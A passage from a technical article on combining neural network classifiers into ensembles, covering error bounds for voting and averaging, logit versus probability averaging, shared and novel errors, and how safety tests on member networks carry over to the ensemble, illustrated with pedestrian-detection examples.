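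Because of this, averaging has a weaker guarantee on its error rate than voting has. If every base network is right, unanimity makes the ensemble right too, so the ensemble can be wrong only where at least one base network is wrong. Writing $e_m$ for the error rate of network $m$,

$$e_{\text{avg}} \leq P(\text{at least one base network is wrong}) \leq \sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m$$

The ensemble's error rate can reach this sum. Suppose three networks are each wrong on a different 10 of 100 pictures. Whenever one is wrong, it gives the right label a probability of 0.05 and the wrong label 0.95, while the other two give the right label 0.55 and the wrong label 0.45. The averaged ensemble is then wrong on 30 pictures, three times as many as any of its members, while a vote is right on all 100. A vote's error rate is never more than twice the average base error rate, but the error rate from averaging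 can be $M$ times that average.

Voting works best when classifiers make their errors on different objects, but this also allows averaging to reach its upper limit on errors. In the best of Kuncheva's arrangements, the vote was right on nine of the ten objects. Averaging could be wrong on all ten if, on each of those nine, the one wrong classifier were much more confident than the other two.

Real networks can be far from this worst case. For one of the bird-classifier designs that Anderson and colleagues tested, five networks had an average error rate of 9.2% on the corrected version of their dataset, so their error rates add up to 46%. But all five were right on 86.3% of the pictures, and the averaged ensemble must be right on those too, so its error rate could be at most 13.7%. Its measured error rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for voting. A tester should therefore count the pictures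 on which at least one network is wrong. This takes no more work than measuring the separate error rates and gives a much tighter limit than adding them.

The possibility of an error rate above the average may seem to contradict a well-known guarantee, which Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, prove for a family of combining rules that includes averaging. For any picture with true label $y$,

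$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) \geq \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_m(y \mid x)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the ensemble's probability. For plain averaging, the inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. But a higher probability for the true label doesn't ensure that the label wins. If the road in the example does have a cyclist on it, the ensemble gives the true label a probability of 0.35, while averaging the networks' logarithms and converting back gives 0.23. The inequality holds, but the ensemble still classifies the road as clear.

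### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Some builders average the logits and apply softmax afterwards. A network's logit for a label is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all its labels. Averaging logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$\bar{p}_{\text{logit}}(k \mid x) = \frac{\prod_{m} p_m(k \mid x)^{1/M}}{\sum_{j}\prod_{m} p_m(j \mid x)^{1/M}}$$

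Unanimity still holds, since the proof also works with logits in place of probabilities. The sum bound holds too, because it needs only unanimity. The main difference is that one network can nearly rule out a label. Razafindralambo and colleagues compare probability averaging to a logical "or" and logit averaging to a logical "and", because a product is small if any factor is small.

The table compares the two methods on four sets of outputs. The second and third rows have only two labels, pedestrian and clear road.

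| Outputs of the base networks | Averaging probabilities | Averaging logits |
|---|---|---|
| The three networks in the road example | clear road, 0.45 | clear road, 0.57 |
| Pedestrian 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 | clear road, 0.62 | clear road, 0.70 |
| Pedestrian 0.90, 0.90 and 0.001 | pedestrian, 0.60 | clear road, 0.70 |
| (0.98, 0.0001, 0.0199) and (0.0001, 0.98, 0.0199) | cyclist and pedestrian tie at 0.49 | clear road, 0.50 |

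In the third row, one network outweighs two that are both 90% confident. Averaging probabilities prevents this, because a network's margin can't exceed 1, and two networks that each give the same label a probability above 0.75 have a combined margin above 1. A difference between logits has no upper limit, so a network with an extreme enough output can outweigh any number of others.

In the last row, one network is 98% confident in cyclist and the other is 98% confident in pedestrian. "Clear road" wins even though both give it less than 2%, because each gives the other's choice a far smaller probability. The earlier confidence condition therefore fails for logit averaging, and no threshold below 1 can replace it. However confident two networks are, short of certainty, they can still produce a novel error if each gives the other's label a small enough probability.

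Logit averaging is still used, however. *E-SMAD* (2026), which combines image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier), prefers it to probability averaging and voting. The stated reasons are that it preserves the relative sizes of the logits and makes the ensemble less sensitive to such changes. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) combined networks that receive different kinds of input, such as sound and video, and found averaging logits crucial.

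For ordinary image ensembles, the choice seems to make little difference to accuracy. In *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023) found no significant difference on balanced datasets. On long-tailed datasets, where a few labels have most of the pictures, logit averaging was better if the networks had been trained with a method that compensates for the imbalance. Razafindralambo and colleagues compared the probabilities that ensembles of ten networks gave to the true labels, and found neither method consistently better across three datasets.

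The choice between averaging logits and averaging probabilities affects confidence more than accuracy. Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, tested both methods on three datasets of small images. Accuracy differed by no more than about 0.2 points, but averaging logits always gave higher average confidence on the test images. This helped when the networks were underconfident. On CIFAR-10, it cut the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.025 for five underconfident networks, but raised it from 0.030 to 0.074 for five overconfident ones.

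They also added so much noise to some of the pictures that they expected the networks to misclassify them. On noisy pictures of clothing, five networks combined by probability averaging had an average confidence of 81% in their wrong answers, and logit averaging raised it to 99.8%. In a larger ensemble, which ran each of five networks 100 times with random parts switched off, logit averaging raised it from 51% to 95%. That ensemble's average confidence in correct answers was only 84% with logit averaging, so a system that flagged low-confidence answers for review would have accepted many of the wrong answers and flagged many of the right ones.

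Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical systems, although they did not test whether calibrating the networks first would remove the problem. Burenko and Vetrov got well-calibrated confidence from averaged logits without later correction, so the problem evidently depends on the networks. But for a pedestrian detector, averaging probabilities also prevents any single network from having unlimited influence and lets the car check the confidence condition. A builder would need to measure a clear gain in accuracy before giving up these advantages.

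### Rules that can overrule unanimous networks

A rule can preserve unanimity without meeting the likelihood guarantee. One such rule takes the highest probability that any network gives to each label, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two networks output (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) and (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), and the first label is correct, the rule lowers that label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.87. Razafindralambo and colleagues use this example to show that the rule breaks the likelihood guarantee. But the rule always returns the label of the most confident network, so it cannot overrule unanimous networks or make a novel error.

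A rule can violate unanimity if it gives a network different weights for different labels. A builder might do this after finding that one network is better at recognising pedestrians and another at recognising clear roads. In the following example, the weights for each label add up to 1, as in an ordinary weighted average.

| | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A's output | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
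| Network B's output | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weight of network A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight of network B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted score | 0.175 | 0.410 | 0.435 |

Both networks choose "pedestrian", but the ensemble returns "clear road". If a pedestrian is there, the ensemble is wrong on a picture that every base network gets right. This cannot happen under voting or plain averaging. The proof of unanimity requires both sides of each network's inequality to be multiplied by the same weight, but here network A's 0.50 for pedestrian is multiplied by 0.1 and its 0.45 for clear road by 0.9. Giving each network one weight for all labels restores unanimity and still lets a builder rely more on the better networks.

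Logit adjustment has a similar effect. It changes each label's logit by an amount that depends on how common the label was in training, so that the classifier doesn't neglect rare labels. *VICAL* (2026) studies its use in ensembles trained on unbalanced sets of pictures. Suppose two networks each give clear road 0.60 and pedestrian 0.40, and an adjustment after averaging triples the score for pedestrian. The scores become 0.60 and 1.20, and the ensemble returns "pedestrian" although both networks chose "clear road". A car maker may want this result, since missing a pedestrian is worse than braking unnecessarily.

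*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) uses different adjustments for the networks in an ensemble. Their combination is unbiased only if the adjustments satisfy a joint constraint and the networks are well calibrated. If all the networks choose the same label after adjustment, averaging their adjusted logits also gives that label, but it may not give a label that they would all have chosen before adjustment. A tester who compares the ensemble with its members therefore has to record whether the comparison uses the members' labels from before or after adjustment.

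The trained combiner in a stacked ensemble, which Stamp, Chandak and colleagues (2021) call a meta-classifier in *On Ensemble Learning*, doesn't guarantee unanimity either. It might learn, for instance, that when all the networks label an object a road sign with a confidence of about 0.6, the object is usually a pedestrian in a bright jacket. It could then correct an error that all the networks make, which no rule with unanimity can do. But it would also mislabel a real road sign as a pedestrian if the networks' outputs were the same.

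The sum bound doesn't apply to such a combiner, which can be wrong even if the base networks never are. Even a trained combiner with only one weight per network can overrule unanimous networks if training makes some of the weights negative.

Some builders average the networks' internal weights instead of their outputs, which produces a single network that takes less computation to run than an ensemble. This method can also reject a label that every original network chose. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a number $a$, multiplies the result by a number $b$, and reports a pedestrian if the final result is positive. An input of 2 gives 2 both in a network with $a = b = 1$ and in one with $a = b = -1$, so both networks report a pedestrian. Averaging their weights gives $a = b = 0$, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input and never reports a pedestrian.

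Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because very different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Builders who average weights therefore usually start from copies of one trained network and train each a little further, which keeps their weights close. This makes a bad result less likely but does not restore the guarantee, so the averaged network needs the same tests as a newly trained one.

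## What has been measured on trained networks

The proofs show which errors an ensemble can make, but not how often it makes them on real pictures. No published study seems to count common, shared, unique and novel errors separately. Several studies, including those of MRI scans and bird pictures, give part of the count, but there is still no measured rate of novel errors.

### The closest published count

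*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) came closest. It tested 17 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, and combined their answers in a vote that gave more weight to the more accurate models. The table groups the questions by which models were right.

| Models that were right | Share of questions | Score of best model | Score of weighted vote |
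|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 41.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| The best model and the majority | 47.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| The best model but not the majority | 2.5% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Some models but not the best one | 7.1% | 0% | 30.6% |
| None | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark gives partial credit by comparing each answer with those of ten people, which is why the scores in the first row are below 100%.

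Overall, the vote scored 86.70% and the best model 86.29%, a gain of 0.41 points. Multiplying the shares by the scores shows that the vote gained about 2.2 points on questions the best model got wrong and lost about 2.0 points on questions where the majority overruled the best model's right answer. These negative flips cancelled most of the gain from corrections. On another benchmark, GQA, the vote scored 64.02% and the best single model 64.25%, so the flips outweighed the corrections.

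These rows do not separate unique errors from shared ones, because the second row can include both questions that one model missed and questions that five missed. The table can't contain novel errors, because the models voted.

### How to count the errors from saved outputs

Anyone with a test set and the networks' saved outputs can make the full count. For each picture, the tester needs every network's probability for every label, since the top labels alone are not enough to recompute the average. The tester then records three things: how many networks were wrong, whether the ensemble was right, and whether any network returned the ensemble's label. The novel error rate over $N$ pictures is

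$$\text{novel error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\text{ens}}(x_i) \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_{\text{ens}}(x_i) \notin \{\hat{y}_1(x_i), \dots, \hat{y}_M(x_i)\}\big]$$

The following invented counts are for three networks combined by averaging and tested on 10,000 pictures.

| Networks wrong | Pictures | Ensemble right | Ensemble wrong, with a label some network gave | Novel error |
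|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no error) | 8,900 | 8,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (unique error) | 500 | 450 | 44 | 6 |
| 2 (shared error) | 300 | 90 | 200 | 10 |
| 3 (common error) | 300 | 5 | 290 | 5 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,445 | 534 | 21 |

The three networks classify 93.3% of the pictures correctly on average, and the ensemble classifies 94.5% correctly. Despite this gain, there are 21 novel errors and 310 negative flips across the three networks. Each of the 50 unique errors that the ensemble failed to correct counts as two negative flips, and each of the 210 uncorrected shared errors counts as one. The zeros in the first row follow from the networks' unanimity. A nonzero count in their place would mean that either the software has a bug or the combining rule can overrule unanimous networks.

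Common errors should be checked before they are treated as failures of the networks, because the labels may be at fault. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, describes significant noise and ambiguity in the benchmark's labels. If the official label is wrong, or if a photograph shows two objects and the label names only one, the picture can count as a common error even when every network gives a reasonable answer.

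### How often two networks make the same mistake

When several networks misclassify the same image, whether a vote can correct the error depends on whether they choose the same wrong class. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured this on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of ensemble. The first consisted of networks trained from different random starts. For the second, they trained two copies of a network from the same start on separate halves of the data, then took networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two copies. The second method needs only two training runs, but the resulting networks have similar weights.

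| Design and source of the networks | Both wrong, same label | Both wrong, different labels | Vote right | Average right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, similar weights | 19.7% | 4.5% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| ResNet, different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| VGG, similar weights | 19.6% | 4.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| VGG, different starts | 11.2% | 7.6% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Simple network, similar weights | 24.5% | 16.5% | 50.4% | 52.4% |
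| Simple network, different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 52.1% | 53.8% |

When two ResNets trained from different starting weights were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 56% of the time. For two ResNets with similar weights, the figure was 81%. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong labels, they would have matched 11% of the time. A vote is least able to correct errors where the networks give the same wrong label, and the ensembles with more of these errors were less accurate.

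Averaging beat voting in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The study does not break down this gain, so some of it may come from correcting common errors, and novel errors may have made it smaller.

Networks of similar design also tend to fail together. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports that the errors of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of simpler classifiers. The researchers work for insurers, who want to know whether many customers' systems could fail at once. They trained the classifiers on only 2,000 images, tested them on 500 and did not try to make them accurate, so the result is weak evidence of how closely the errors of well-trained networks coincide.

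Bugaud found the same tendency in much stronger models. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 if they came from the same family, such as the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 if they came from different families. Bugaud calculated from all the correlations that the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. Correlations between pairs can't determine how well a vote will do, but this figure does show that the number of models in an ensemble is a poor measure of how many independent votes it has. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models, where combining different families barely reduced the errors they shared.

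One remedy is to let each family cast one vote. This raised the score from 0% to 26% on questions where the majority had overruled the best model, but lowered it by 1.5 points on questions that both had answered correctly. The second group of questions was 19 times as large, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. A version that gave accurate families more weight beat the ordinary weighted vote by 0.49 points.

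### Two networks at 76% that reach 83% together

The largest gain in this literature from combining two ImageNet networks comes from a pair trained in very different ways. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, which scored 76.5%, with ALIGN, which had learned to match pictures to text and scored 75.5% without any training on ImageNet's labels. Together they scored 83.4%.

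The researchers explain such gains with two measurements. Error inconsistency is the share of pictures that exactly one of the two networks gets right. The conversion rate is the share of those pictures that the ensemble gets right. Write $\bar{a}$ for the networks' average accuracy, $d$ for the error inconsistency and $r$ for the conversion rate. Both networks are right on $\bar{a} - d/2$ of the pictures, and by unanimity the ensemble is right on all of those. It is also right on $rd$ of the pictures that split the networks. If $c$ is the share of pictures on which it corrects a common error, its accuracy is

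$$a_{\text{ens}} = \bar{a} + \left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d + c$$

An ensemble that agrees with the right network only half the time is therefore no more accurate than the average of the two, however often they disagree. For ResNet-50 and ALIGN, the gain over the average is 7.4 points. Unless the ensemble corrected common errors, exactly one of the two networks must have been right on at least 14.8% of the pictures. If that share were 20%, the conversion rate would be 87%, and the ensemble would be wrong on the other 13% of those pictures. These would make up 2.6% of all pictures, and each would be a negative flip for one network or the other.

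When the networks' training methods differed more, their errors overlapped less and the conversion rate rose. The conversion rate seems to have risen because the networks specialised. CLIP, another network trained on pictures with text, was better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better on animals and other natural subjects. Each tended to be more confident than the other on the pictures that only it got right, so its answer became the ensemble's. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random starts showed no such difference in confidence.

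Combining a network with a less accurate one can also raise accuracy, but the gain depends on the pair. Adding ALIGN, which scored 75.5% alone, to EfficientNet-B3 raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9%. Adding it to BiT raised accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.2%.

Adding a second network helps least when the first is already confident in its answer. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) sorted ImageNet pictures by confidence and found that a second network reduced errors on the low-confidence pictures but not on the high-confidence ones. A second network with a different, stronger design helped over a much wider range, but made no difference for the most confident fifth. The networks were old, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the pattern also held for ensembles of ResNet-50. In a pedestrian detector, confident mistakes are the worrying ones because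 they give no signal for the car to slow down.

### Disagreement compared with error

A builder with one trained network may want to know whether training more is worth the cost. Theisen and colleagues answer this for voting with two ratios. The improvement rate is the fraction of the average error that the vote removes. The disagreement-error ratio is the chance that two randomly drawn networks give different labels, divided by the average error rate (the same network may be drawn twice). In symbols,

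$$\text{EIR} = \frac{\bar{e} - e_{\text{vote}}}{\bar{e}}, \qquad \text{DER} = \frac{\text{disagreement rate}}{\bar{e}}$$

For an ensemble that meets their competence condition, which rules out an excess of narrow defeats, they proved that

$$\text{DER} \geq \text{EIR} \geq \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. Suppose the networks are wrong on 10% of pictures on average. If they disagree on 5%, the ratio is 0.5, so the vote can remove at most half of the errors and will still be wrong on at least 5% of pictures. If they disagree on 16% and there are ten labels, the ratio is 1.6 and the vote must remove at least 28% of the errors, which brings its error rate to 7.2% or less. The lower limit is useful only for high ratios. With ten labels it says nothing beyond what competence already guarantees until the ratio passes about 1.44.

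The ratio predicted the gain well in experiments. The correlation between the two was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings, which covered several kinds of classifier and four datasets. But the slope of the line relating the gain to the ratio differed between kinds of classifier, even on the same data, so a builder can't calculate the gain from the ratio alone.

Theisen and colleagues also found that networks which fit their training data perfectly gain less from voting. They trained ensembles of five ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks that made no errors on their training pictures. Such networks are common in current practice. Random forests, which combine decision trees, were an exception because they kept their full gain even after the trees fit the training data perfectly.

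### Forcing networks to disagree

If disagreement predicts the gain, a builder might try to train ensemble members to disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this on nearly 600 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained the members together and added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised differences between their outputs. They used four versions of the method and varied its strength.

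Rewarding differences between members helped ensembles of very small networks, such as ResNet 8, but consistently harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet 18, which is itself small by current standards. Penalising differences did little harm to ensembles of the larger networks and sometimes helped them.

The researchers trace the harm to pictures that the networks were already labelling correctly and with confidence. Their analysis starts from cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. An ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term that measures how much their predictions differ:

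$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity}$$

Suppose two networks both give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95, and there is a pedestrian. The average loss and the ensemble's loss are both 0.051, and the diversity is zero. If the extra training term pushes the probabilities apart, to 0.99 and 0.75, diversity rises to 0.010, but the average loss rises to 0.149, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.139. When every network is right and nearly certain, they can differ only slightly unless one of them gets worse. Large networks make confident, correct predictions on most pictures, so the added loss on those pictures outweighs any benefit on the difficult ones.

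Builders can also get different predictions without such a penalty by combining different designs or training methods. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 further ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Ensembles that mixed designs did slightly better than single-design ensembles with members of similar quality. But choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks differ less from one another.

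The two studies made different comparisons, so this result need not conflict with the jump from 76% to 83%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mostly compared networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%, and the most successful partners had been trained on other data. Abe and colleagues also let accuracy vary. A builder choosing between equally accurate networks should prefer ones trained on different data, but giving up much accuracy to get a different network will usually make the ensemble worse. Neither study shows whether the stronger, more similar networks make more shared errors on the pictures that matter for safety, so a builder still needs to count those errors.

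### What happens as an ensemble grows

As an ensemble grows, its score on one measure can improve steadily even as the ensemble becomes more likely to misclassify some pictures. Mattei and Garreau showed when this happens for ensembles that average their members' outputs.

Cross-entropy improves because it is a convex function of the prediction, which means that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Take $K$ members and leave out each one in turn. This gives $K$ smaller ensembles of $K-1$ members, and the average of their predictions is the prediction of the full ensemble:

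$$\bar{y}_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar{y}_{-j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(\bar{y}_K) \leq \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}L(\bar{y}_{-j})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{-j}$ is the average without member $j$. If the members are interchangeable, as networks from different random starts are before training, all the smaller ensembles have the same expected loss, so the full ensemble's expected loss is no higher than theirs. This holds for every picture, including those the ensemble gets wrong.

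Classification error is not convex, because it is 0 while the right label ranks first and jumps to 1 when another label overtakes it. As an ensemble grows, its average prediction approaches a fixed limit. If the right label ranks first in that limit, adding members eventually makes the ensemble ever more likely to be right, and if it ranks last, ever more likely to be wrong. This theorem assumes independent members and some further mathematical conditions. With two labels, the right label ranks last whenever the limit is wrong, but with a thousand labels it may rank second, and the theorem then guarantees neither outcome.

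An invented example shows both effects on one picture of a melanoma. Each network has a 40% chance of giving melanoma a probability of 0.60 and a 60% chance of giving it 0.35, so the average approaches 0.45 as networks are added.

| Networks averaged | Chance of the right label | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.834 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.811 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.802 |
| Very many | 0% | 0.799 |

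Averaging improves the loss because it removes the low probability of 0.35. It also removes the occasional 0.60 that would have been high enough to give the correct label, so the label gets worse.

This theory explains the melanoma experiment described earlier, in which a growing ensemble became more accurate on some pictures and less accurate on others, while cross-entropy fell on both groups. Mattei and Garreau trained the network on 1,548 pictures, tested it on 443 and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. The pictures were only 28 pixels wide and the members were variants of one network, so the effects may differ in size in ensembles of separately trained networks.

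A builder who chooses an ensemble's size by cross-entropy will always have a reason to add another member, even if accuracy has stopped improving. Mattei says in the lecture slides *Ensembles in machine learning* that ensembles do extremely well on measures like cross-entropy but are less impressive on accuracy. Accuracy on the dangerous pictures matters most for a car that acts on the winning label.

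*ELODI* (2022) explains why software updates cause fewer negative flips when they replace an ensemble with a newly trained one than when they replace a single network with another. If all the networks in both ensembles have the same design, the difference between the ensembles' logits has a mean of zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of members, so the typical difference with nine networks is a third of that with one. Results varied much more for ensembles of mixed designs. These findings do not limit the number of flips between an ensemble and its own members.

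### Shared errors when the pictures change

Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, which can hide the errors that networks share. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) examined an aerial image of farmland that is a standard benchmark for classifying crops and other land cover. The usual procedure assigns pixels to the training and test sets at random, which leaves 47.7% of the test pixels right next to a training pixel, often in the same field.

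The researchers instead left an unused strip between the training and test areas. They tested ten kinds of classifier, from a random forest to recent neural networks, and trained each five times. With equal amounts of training data, every kind did worse on the separated test than on the random one. The average drop was 0.147 on a score from 0 to 1 that gives each type of land cover equal weight. The ranking also changed, with one network falling from third place to eighth, behind two much older methods. Choosing or weighting ensemble members by their scores on the random test would have favoured the wrong ones.

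All ten kinds of classifier were wrong on the same 1,156 pixels in all five training runs, about 3% of the 39,191 in the test. In one run, on the pixels that every classifier missed, 83% of the wrong labels came from mistaking one particular type of land cover for another, so an average of more than eight of the ten classifiers gave the same wrong label. The researchers didn't combine the classifiers, but a vote would have been wrong on all 1,156 pixels, and averaging would usually have had to overcome a large majority for one wrong label. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two types look too similar in the recorded light for any of these designs to separate them. Adding more designs of the same sort would be unlikely to help, but a sensor that recorded something else might.

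These shared errors are unlike those of the website classifiers described earlier, which were often all wrong but rarely gave the same wrong answer. A car maker can't assume that very different networks are right when they agree.

All the members of an ensemble can also fail at once when the source of the images changes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested an ensemble that detects AI-generated images. It was right on 94.7% of one collection and 50.0% of another, which is no better than guessing. The best single detector also did no better than guessing on the second collection, falling from 0.996 to 0.456 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. According to the study, it had done well on the first collection because those images came from the same generator as its training images.

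The second collection had only 80 images, too few to rank the detectors or to show whether combining them made things worse. The ensemble's score fell by 0.039 more than the best detector's, and an earlier draft of the study presented this as evidence that combining them had amplified the problem. The final version withdraws that claim and reports only that the ensemble gave no visible protection.

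## Why a test passed by every base network can be failed by the ensemble

An ensemble can fail a safety test that every one of its base networks passes. A car maker that combines networks which have each passed a set of tests can therefore only sometimes reuse those results instead of testing the ensemble from scratch. The reason for the failure depends on the kind of test.

### One picture with one right answer

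Suppose a test picture shows a pedestrian, and only "pedestrian" counts as a pass. If every base network passes, the ensemble passes too, whether it votes or averages, because both rules choose any class that every network ranks first. A manufacturer with pictures from past accidents could run each new network on them separately and know that the ensemble will get right every picture that all the networks get right.

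However, the guarantee holds only for pictures that every network gets right. Five networks that each get 99 of 100 pictures right may fail on five different ones, and the guarantee then covers only the other 95. It also covers only the pictures in the test. In the next frame of the same video, the pedestrian has moved slightly, and one network may change its answer.

### Several acceptable answers

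A car has to brake for both cyclists and pedestrians, so a tester may not mind if a network confuses the two. A classifier passes a safe-set test if it returns any label from a set of acceptable ones, such as all the labels for road users.

If every network passes the test, an ensemble that uses a plurality vote also passes, because the winning label has at least one vote and every vote went to a label in the safe set. This is not guaranteed when a label needs more than half of the votes to win. If two networks answer "cyclist", two "pedestrian" and one "motorcyclist", all five pass but the ensemble returns no label, and the result depends on what the car does without one.

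An ensemble that averages its networks' outputs can fail a test that every one of them passes. The earlier example of a cyclist on the road contains such a failure, and adding one more column makes it easier to understand.

| | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Clear road | Any road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Network 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

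All three networks return a road user, but their average returns "clear road". Each network gives road users a total probability of 0.55, but the networks differ in which road user they rank first. Averaging therefore splits the 0.55 between two labels, each of which scores lower than "clear road".

The repair is to add up the road-user probabilities before deciding. "Road user" then wins by 0.55 to 0.45, and if the car needs to know which kind, it can take the road-user label with the highest average, in this case "cyclist". This works in general. A network passes the safe-set test when one of its safe labels has a higher probability than every label outside the safe set $S$. The sum over all its safe labels is then higher still, and averaging preserves the order:

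$$\sum_{k \in S} \bar{p}(k \mid x) > \bar{p}(j \mid x) \quad \text{for every label } j \text{ outside } S$$

The repair can make the car brake on an empty road. Suppose every network gives clear road 0.45, cyclist 0.30 and pedestrian 0.25. All of them return "clear road", but the probabilities for road users add up to 0.55, so the repaired ensemble reports a road user and the car brakes. The repaired rule therefore keeps unanimity for labels inside the safe set but loses it for labels outside. The maker can no longer count the networks' passes on pictures of clear roads as passes for the ensemble, and has to run the ensemble on those pictures.

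In the road example, an ensemble that averages logits has to add up each network's road-user probabilities before combining the networks. The total is 0.55 for every network, so the combined result is also 0.55. Adding up the probabilities after averaging the logits gives only 0.43, and "clear road" still wins. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, the order makes no difference.

### A limit on the error rate

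Suppose the requirement is an error rate of at most 1%, and each of five networks passes with exactly 60 errors on the same 6,000 test pictures, for 300 errors in total. By the earlier bounds, a vote can fail on 100 pictures (1.67%) if three networks give the same wrong label on each one. Averaging can fail on 300 pictures (5%) if every error falls on a different picture and the wrong network is always confident enough.

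For the members' results alone to prove that the ensemble meets the 1% limit, each network would need an error rate of at most 0.6% if the ensemble votes, or 0.2% if it averages. Ensembles usually do better than their average member, so these figures show what the separate tests can prove but are poor predictors of the ensemble's actual error rate. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) warns that overconfident networks may dominate an average. In its experiments, however, calibrating the networks first made little difference to the ensemble's performance, possibly because they were only slightly underconfident before calibration.

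The gap can be much larger for a particular kind of error. On a test set made up entirely of pictures like the road example, each network would have a miss rate of 0% and the averaged ensemble 100%. Adding up the road-user probabilities before comparing them with "clear road" prevents this, and the ensemble's miss rate is then at most the sum of the networks' miss rates. A plurality vote can also miss road users that most of the networks detect, since "clear road" can win with two votes out of five if the other three networks name three different road users. Leaving ties aside, five networks that each miss 1% of road users could miss up to 2.5% as an ensemble. Counting all road-user votes together brings the limit back to 1.67%.

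If every base network meets a limit on cross-entropy, the ensemble that averages them meets it too, because the ensemble's loss on a picture is never more than the average of its members' losses. The same is true of other convex measures that Mattei and Garreau discuss, such as the Brier score, which squares the differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth.

### Calibrated networks, underconfident ensemble

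A builder might expect that averaging several calibrated networks gives a calibrated ensemble. It usually gives an underconfident one. The ensemble's confidence is the average probability that the networks give to the winning label, and no network can give that label more than it gives its own favourite:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(\hat{y}_{\text{avg}} \mid x) \leq \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_m(k \mid x)$$

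Now take the average over all test pictures. The left side becomes the ensemble's average confidence $C_{\text{ens}}$. The right side becomes the networks' average confidence, which equals their average accuracy $\bar{a}$ if they are calibrated. If the ensemble's accuracy $a_{\text{ens}}$ is no lower than that,

$$C_{\text{ens}} \leq \bar{a} \leq a_{\text{ens}}$$

The first inequality is strict as soon as one network prefers a different label on one picture. For example, if the networks are calibrated with an accuracy of 80% and the ensemble reaches 84%, its average confidence is at most 80%, at least four points too low. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) showed this in a different form by proving that an ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member if average confidence matches accuracy for every network and for the ensemble. So if an ensemble achieves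 the accuracy gain it was built for, either the ensemble or at least one of its networks must be miscalibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, reached the same conclusion for two labels without assuming anything about accuracy. Their measure $D$ is the average squared error of the probabilities minus the error that would be expected if the probabilities were right. It is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an average of $M$ networks,

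$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D(p_m) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,n} \mathbb{E}\big[(p_m - p_n)^2\big]$$

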